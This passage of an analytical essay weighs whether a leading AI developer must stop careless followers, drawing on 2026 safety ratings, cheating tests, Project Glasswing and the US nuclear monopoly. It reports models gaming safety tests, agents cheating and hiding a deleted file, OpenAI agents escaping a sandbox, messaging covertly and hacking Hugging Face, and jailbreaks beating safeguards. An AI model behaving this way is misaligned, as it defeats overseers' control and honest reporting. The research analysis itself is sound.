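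In the summer of 2026, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions for lack of compute, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. The shortage was partly China's own choice. President Trump had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that the American commerce secretary said in April that none had gone to China, because Beijing would not let companies buy them. Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap. In Egypt Independent, the consultant Paul Triolo says that AI developers "can't get the volume" from them.

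Chinese companies could get round the chip controls by renting chips abroad until 19 November 2026, when the United States began to require licences for their use of large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. It also reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

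A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that each Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier on release day, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was by Raschka's count. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag ranges from two to fourteen months and averages eight. If the new models are also further behind on release day, the lag grows by the same amount. But several Chinese companies releasing at different times would shorten the wait between new models, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that week, with a new design that the company says matches models three or four times the size.

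### How much of the window can the leader choose?

These measures might add a few months to China's lag, and they work best together. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could weaken the chip controls, because copying a capability takes less compute than building it from scratch.

The leader's own conduct could matter more. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They distinguish the abilities Chinese companies get from their own chips, talent and data from those they get from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If Chinese companies rely heavily on American products, a leader that withheld a dangerous model might have well over the four to ten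 months that current lags suggest. Withholding it would gain much less time if they rely mostly on their own work, as the case for reinforcement learning implies. Nobody has tested this, because no leading company has stopped selling its models.

Export controls also don't slow the closest followers, which are other American companies. These companies have been matching record-setting models within weeks, and they buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. To lengthen the leader's lead over them, the US government would have to restrain American companies, or the companies would have to agree to restrain themselves.

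DeepSeek is an imperfect guide to the window in Yudkowsky's argument because OpenAI had already shown that a model could reason its way through hard problems, and DeepSeek could measure its progress on public tests. A follower pursuing a capability that the leader had kept secret would not know that it was possible, or which of many expensive experiments to try first, and might take much longer than four months. But two companies that scale up similar methods on similar chips can also reach the same dangerous ability independently, in which case the leader's secrecy would not delay the second one at all.

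## Are the developers who catch up less careful?

According to premise 3, at least one follower will be careless enough to cause a catastrophe. That could be true because followers take less care than the leader, or just because there are many of them. People also often confuse two meanings of "care".

### Safeguards and alignment

Safeguards stop people from misusing a model. For example, the model refuses to help build a weapon, software screens conversations, and staff ban users who keep trying. Alignment concerns the goals the model itself pursues. Neither guarantees the other, since a model with no aims of its own that did whatever its user asked would help a terrorist, and a model that refused every dangerous request could still deceive its developer.

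Yudkowsky's careless follower loses control of its AI, so his version of premise 3 is about alignment. Most published comparisons measure safeguards, because refusals are easy to count. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces a "Safety Index" and mentions recent incidents in which models pursued goals with harmful side effects. But the index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, not how prone they are to such incidents. The company calls the index a first step.

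The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, separately tests how often an attacker gets help with biological weapons and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed the first test 2.9 per cent of the time and the second 0.8 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed them 6.2 and 8.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who can use an unguarded model. If a million people download one, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. The risk of losing control depends more on the number of separately trained models than on the number of copies, because copies of one model start with the same aims.

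### What many developers do to the odds

For *n* developers that each independently have a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the earlier calculation for five followers becomes:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5 per cent, the total is about 23 per cent for five developers and 64 per cent for twenty. Nobody has measured *p*, so the 5 per cent is only an illustration. Still, the formula shows that premise 3 doesn't require followers to be less careful than the leader, because twenty equally careful developers could be very dangerous together.

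The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which often fails in practice. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a small example. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2 per cent of runs. If the five runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once with 95 per cent of the requests. It actually did so with 68.3 per cent, because it refused some requests every time.

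Shared methods link developers' risks in a similar way. In every column of the table, each developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and only the link between their risks changes. In the middle column, half of that risk comes from a single flaw that affects all of them. In the last column, there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment is easy and nobody fails, and a 10 per cent chance that it is so hard that each developer has a 50 per cent chance of failing.

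| Number of developers | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | Alignment easy or hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 10% |

If all of the risk came from flaws common to every developer's AI, twenty developers would be no more dangerous than one. The AI that the leader used to stop its rivals would also be as untrustworthy as theirs. Shared risk therefore weakens the case for a pivotal act, because followers add less danger and the leader's own AI is more likely to fail in the cases where theirs would.

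American and Chinese models share a weakness in that they increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

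The Chinese outlet 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) gives figures for newer models. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found explicit suspicion of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 27.7 per cent for its predecessor. Such awareness appeared in a DeepSeek model in 77 to 95 per cent of cases when a test contained an obvious safety conflict, and in 25 to 67 per cent when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research. This suspicion may not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, companies that rely on similar tests could all miss the same problem.

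#### What regulation changes

Rules can lower *p* for every developer they cover. If they cut it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent for all twenty, the total risk falls from 64 per cent to 18 per cent. But if one developer escapes the rules and has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total is 59 per cent even with the other nineteen at 1 per cent. Regulation therefore has to reach the least careful developer, not just improve the average.

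Safety oversight of AI developers was still patchy in late 2026. 新智元 reports that the European Union's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August. Developers of frontier models there must run evaluations and assess systemic risks. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. A voluntary federal review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly left out open-source models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

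### How good are the followers' safeguards?

The clearest evidence that followers take less care is GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai that trailed the American frontier by only months. The Next Web reports that it refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, meaning no document setting out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them.

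CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like these ten, which would explain why the two results were so different. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

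Moonshot's Kimi K3 was no better protected against this kind of use. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out hacking operations. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got around the refusals by asking again.

Better refusal training would have limited benefit, because anyone who downloads a model can alter it and can often easily undo that training. AISI explains that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Unlike a closed developer, it can fix a weak safeguard only in its next model. Open release also has benefits, including for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

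Followers differ widely in how careful they are. In Arena's test, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied with dangerous requests in 3.6 per cent of runs. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, at 8.4 per cent, compared with 44.2 per cent for MiniMax. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way, so we can't tell from these results whether the best followers match the leaders.

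#### Signs of improvement

Some of the Chinese developers who are catching up have started to take more precautions. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai decided in August to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The delay was short for a release that nobody can undo, but it shows that the company recognised the danger. In October, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced an alignment and preparedness department. A Chinese testing organisation found that a newer DeepSeek model had improved on several safety measures, as 新智元 reports.

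China also regulates its AI companies, but Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, says the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, voluntarily signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish a safety framework. It had still not published one two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

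Followers can copy safety methods as well as capabilities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that leading developers already use. FAR.AI also measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four closed models. Its attempts failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Two rich companies had not adopted defences their competitors were already using, which suggests that followers' safeguards depend less on whether they can copy good methods than on whether they want to pay for them.

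### Which companies rate best overall?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison. For its July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3. The "existential safety" grade covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control.

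| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The three companies with the most capable models took the top three places in the ratings, which fits the claim that followers are less careful. But the ratings partly measure openness, so a company that did good safety work in private would score badly. Answering the institute's survey counts towards the grade, and the five companies that answered it took the top five places.

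Nationality explains little, since the failing companies are American, Chinese and French. The low rating for xAI matters most for the shrinking-window argument, because in 2025 xAI was the first company to match OpenAI's o3, less than three months after o3's release. If the index is roughly right, a careless developer can be close behind the leader, and the first dangerous rival could catch up well before the open-weight developers do.

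Gray Swan's cheating test comes closer to measuring alignment. It put agents in 25 situations where they could satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly, or could do something they shouldn't to finish it. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Cheating like this is far less serious than destroying the world, but Anthropic research published in August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

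Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, the Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, and four open-weight models in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. The open-weight developers included Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Two closed models from large American companies had the highest rates, Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

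These differences are too large to be noise, even with wide margins of error, but they may not last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent, so a developer can improve a lot between models. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material the models were working on.

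### The leaders' own record in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of agents in 2026, although they do well in these comparisons. 虎嗅网's *Agent“越狱”的120小时，与一份“粗制滥造”的真相* (2026) traces OpenAI's case to May, when the company accidentally gave agents hacking exercises that were impossible to complete. The agents found a flaw in their closed test environment and set up a secret message board. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages. In July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face and took full control of at least one server.

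They seem to have been trying mainly to fool the system that scored the exercise, and very few considered telling a human. OpenAI noticed the break-in more than a week after it began. It gave outside investigators six days on site and a narrow remit.

新智元 reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had reached the real internet and entered organisations' working systems. Claude had mistaken what it first encountered for part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers these cases and a fourth, and judges the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had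 hacked three companies.

Britain's AISI saw similar conduct in its own tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes agents taking unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

The leaders may report more incidents than their followers without being less careful. They run more agents, their agents are better at hacking, and a company that never checks its logs won't find incidents to report. But the incidents do show that the leaders could not reliably contain or watch their own systems, even in tests they had designed. They also happened during internal testing, where refusing dangerous requests from the public makes no difference, so *p* for the leader isn't close to zero.

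The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could check.

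### Can a developer know that it is the careful one?

Premise 3 is convenient for whoever uses it. A company knows its own precautions and the good intentions behind them, but it sees mostly its rivals' public failures. Suppose five companies each estimate their own risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 per cent and each rival's at 10 per cent. Each then calculates a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will cause a catastrophe, and concludes that it should build powerful AI first and stop them, though at most one of the five can be right.

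This objection doesn't refute the statistical form of the premise, because stopping other developers reduces the number of chances for disaster even if the leader is only as careful as they are. But a leader that argues this way has to apply the same probability of disaster, *p*, to itself, so it can't assume that its own AI is safe to use for stopping them.

The reply is that some differences are real and visible to outsiders. Three organisations using different methods reached similarly poor verdicts on xAI. Its models were easy to jailbreak and cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs, and the company received a failing grade. Sacrifices are also better evidence than promises. OpenAI gave up the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after a safety review, which a company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to do. A leader that relied on such evidence could have fair grounds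 for thinking itself more careful than a particular rival.

However, all of these are comparisons between developers, and a pivotal act requires an AI that is safe enough in absolute terms. The best grade any company received for existential safety was a D+. Even the most careful developer in the industry could therefore have no system it can trust with such a task.

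## Can the leader protect the world during its head start without stopping its rivals?

An AI that nobody should trust with a pivotal act may still be reliable enough for smaller protective jobs, such as repairing software or helping with alignment research. Premise 4 assumes that these jobs would not be enough, because only stopping the followers will prevent a catastrophe in time.

### Yudkowsky's case against weak acts

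In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act" because none exists. Such an act would stop every other dangerous AI, but an AI too weak to be a threat could carry it out. People who want to stop AI development today face opponents who are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. If an easy act were enough, somebody could carry it out now without AI. The leader therefore needs a system that can work out things people can't, and Yudkowsky thinks a system that powerful is dangerous unless its developers have aligned it. He compares it to a reactor core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents that.

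He judges milder proposals by whether they would stop the next developer. One example is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He writes that this would not stop Facebook AI Research, and that if somebody did stop that laboratory, an open-source group would destroy the world after a year. He also rejects the idea of training an AI on millions of easy, harmless exercises and then using it to save the world. Developers can't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so it would have to apply its training to work very unlike anything it had practised.

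The step from "people can't do this now" to "it takes an AI that can outthink people" is too quick. Some jobs haven't been done only because there aren't enough experts. Thousands of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could do such a job, and people could understand and check each piece of the work. Yudkowsky could accept this and still reply that none of these jobs would stop the next developer. The dispute is then about whether the world can survive a careless developer catching up or has to prevent it.

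### Christiano's case for many smaller measures

Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Christiano thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger through several measures, none of which has to be decisive on its own. It could speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI might do. It could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively, which might include badly protected computers or profitable opportunities that nobody has yet taken.

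A made-up example shows how small measures could add up. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that a careless developer causes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within three years is then 52 per cent. If three separate measures each halve the monthly chance, the three-year chance falls to about 9 per cent. But it still rises to 59 per cent over 30 years, so the protection has to keep improving. The example also assumes that each measure works against whatever AI the follower builds. If a superhuman AI could get round all three, as Yudkowsky expects, they would hardly reduce the risk.

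Christiano expects progress to be gradual enough for protection to keep up. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He expects weaker AIs to have either transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology. A careless follower's AI would then face defenders with strong AI of their own. Yudkowsky instead expects a sudden jump in capability, which would leave the follower's AI facing an almost unprepared world.

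Even with gradual progress, AI might help capability research more than alignment research. Developers can score a new training method by how well the resulting model performs, but they have no comparable score for whether a model's aims are good. This makes it harder to train an AI to make progress on alignment. Christiano responds to a related worry by arguing that people can check an AI's proposals, since verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research.

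Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates the difficulties of the pivotal act itself. A company strong enough to restrict the world's computers could also impose a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano admits that strict rules on AI would be a historically unusual political success, but he thinks their chances are much better than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival. He also thinks that preferring a seizure of power requires extreme confidence that ordinary politics will fail.

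Some researchers prefer the term "AI defence system", meaning a lasting arrangement in which aligned AI protects the world from unaligned AI. The term doesn't specify what form the protection takes, and the alignment researcher Andrew Critch favours having many institutions share the work of making the world safe. Whatever form it takes, the AI must be aligned and strong enough to withstand an attacker, so a defence system still requires verification. It may let the leader build trust in stages, starting with tasks where mistakes can be corrected.

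### What Anthropic did with Mythos Preview

The clearest real case of a leader using a short lead for defence began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and warned that the technology might spread to people who weren't committed to using it safely.

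Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source security.

The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The developers of all three programs have since fixed these flaws.

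In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

### How long did the lead last?

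OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. AISI dates both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to April 2026 and counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model took over all of The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. GPT-5.5 later also succeeded in 3 of 10. By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second network, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports.

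The two models were less equal than these results suggest. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Both models had scored near the maximum on early benchmarks, which hid the difference. That advantage didn't last long either. In late June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

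Anthropic's lead may have been small from the start in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in a blog post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Mythos was no better at finding them than other models. The security company Aisle said in June that its own AI tools were beating Mythos in several tests. If they were right, both defenders and attackers could have started much of the work without Mythos Preview.

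A model that anyone can download helps criminals more than one that OpenAI controls. In April, the security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). At the end of July, UK AISI and CAISI still found Kimi K3 well below the frontier. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, during which it gave the model to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had. A researcher quoted by the reporters Baptista and Chen believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

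By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but an outside security firm, Irregular, also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had tested. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models.

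So defenders had a head start of about five months over people who needed an open-weight model. That is slightly less than Stamos predicted and less than the low end of Anthropic's forecast, although Anthropic was predicting when *many* companies would catch up.

### How much did defenders repair?

Finding flaws was the easy part. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

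Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its results for high-severity and critical flaws show where the work slowed down:

| Stage by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts had confirmed both the flaw and its severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the project's maintainers | 530 |
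| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because maintainers asked to see them immediately. Maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. These results were also early, since the industry convention is to allow 90 days before making a flaw public, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow.

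More followed, but slowly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records when the project was nearly five months old. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Anthropic had 26,153 findings of all severities and had reported fewer than a tenth of them to maintainers. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

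The May results implied that the open-source scan had found nearly 3,900 genuine flaws of high or critical severity. If maintainers patched only these flaws, at the average rate of the first five months, they would need nearly four years by the dashboard's count and eight by the ledger's. The rate will probably rise as maintainers work through the reports they already have, and Claude tends to overrate severity, so some of the flaws are less serious than their ratings. Still, the patching seems likely to take much longer than a five-month lead.

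Companies that own their code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly without waiting for volunteers. These figures don't include the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. Those fixes may be the project's largest benefit, and they are harder for outsiders to count. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was.

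These results partly support Christiano's claim that checking is easier than finding. Experts could check each reported flaw by trying to reproduce it, and 90.6 per cent of those they checked were real. But when an AI produces thousands of findings, checking them becomes the slowest step, even if each check is easy. The same could happen in alignment research, where each check would be much harder.

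### Did the head start make people safer?

No disaster had followed by the end of October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. More than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3, he had seen little public evidence of a great change. "Black October" then brought a flood of reports of critical flaws in widely used software. Emergency security teams were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions.

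Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. The wave of reports is also hard to interpret, because either attackers or defenders looking harder for flaws would produce one.

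The lack of a disaster might mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, and nobody can rerun 2026 without Glasswing to find out. Either explanation counts against the idea that a leader must stop its rivals before they gain a dangerous ability. Anthropic did nothing to stop Z.ai, and the world had at least some months to adapt.

Whether this can keep working depends on how long repairs take compared with the lead. If defenders get a new model five months before attackers get its equal, and need a year to repair what it finds, they are exposed for seven months. Cutting the repair time to six months would reduce the exposure to one month, as would extending the lead to eleven months. The leader can help shorten repairs without interfering with its rivals, by paying for reviewers or having its AI write and test patches. Anthropic said in June that it was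 shifting its help in this direction.

Stamos described two ways the contest could develop. If AI is now just past human ability, it can find a huge but finite number of flaws, and defenders could eventually fix them all. But each new model might find kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, and defenders would have to start again with every release. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage, which is much more likely in the first case.

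Even purely defensive work concentrates power in the leader. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Platformer, observed that Anthropic, a private company, now held powerful secret exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. That also made the company's model weights more attractive to thieves.

### Would repairs stop a misaligned AI?

Glasswing mainly protects against people who misuse a model, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a careless follower losing control of a superhuman one. But patching also helps against one danger he lists in *AGI Ruin*, that an AI breaks into large numbers of computers and uses them to build something smarter than itself. Each repaired flaw leaves such an AI one fewer to exploit, so Glasswing is a small example of using up free energy.

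It does nothing about his main example, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the results. Nor would it stop an AI from manipulating the people who run a perfectly secure computer. A superhuman AI might also find flaws that Mythos Preview can't recognise, and its first attack might kill everyone before anyone could write a patch. The simulated networks that Mythos Preview took over had no defenders, so even its hacking results are weak evidence of how a strong attacker would fare against a strong defence.

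Other defences, such as screening DNA orders or watching for AI systems that copy themselves, could cover some of these routes. But to hold off a superhuman AI with unforeseen abilities, the leader would probably need a similarly powerful system, and would have to trust it with wide access to the world's computers and laboratories. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to such a system. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger if a follower's AI becomes superhuman in one jump than if years of weaker systems come first, because those years would give defenders time to improve and to learn which of their own AIs they can trust.

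## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949?

The United States has already had to choose between stopping a rival and living with one. It exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949. During those four years, American officials knew that another country would eventually catch up, and some people urged them to start a preventive war before that happened. A state starts a preventive war because it believes that war is coming anyway and that waiting would be more dangerous, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an enemy attack that is about to begin.

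### How long did Americans expect to be alone?

In April 1945, less than two weeks after Harry Truman became president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him that no other nation could build the bomb for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually (Stimson, *Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945).

Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb varied enormously. Those in the table come mainly from historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. The estimate by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the United States' wartime research, comes from a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

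| Forecaster | When | Time until a Soviet bomb | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | 1960–65 |
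| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 4 to 7 years | 1950–53 |
| Intelligence analysts | July 1948 | Probably 5 years, at least 2 | 1953 |

Bush and Conant came closest to predicting when the monopoly would end. Their estimate was slightly too short if counted from when they wrote it, and almost exact if counted from the end of the war. Groves's estimate to the Senate was about four or five times too long.

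American intelligence estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb became less accurate over time. The first estimate, made with very little evidence, gave 1950 as a possibility. By July 1948, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The analysts repeated the same dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

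Washington also learned of the Soviet test only after it had happened, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the American system for detecting foreign tests had been running routinely only since that spring. Soviet statements didn't help, since the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had hinted in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb was already out, nearly two years before the test. Gordin points out that the Soviets had reason to claim a bomb before they had one, to deter an attack, and to keep quiet after testing one until they could build more.

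### Why were the forecasts so far out?

The people who knew most about uranium overestimated how scarce it was. Groves had secretly helped to put 97 per cent of the world's known supply under Allied control, and most people thought the metal was rare. The best Allied ore was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 per cent, and the shortage slowed them down. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

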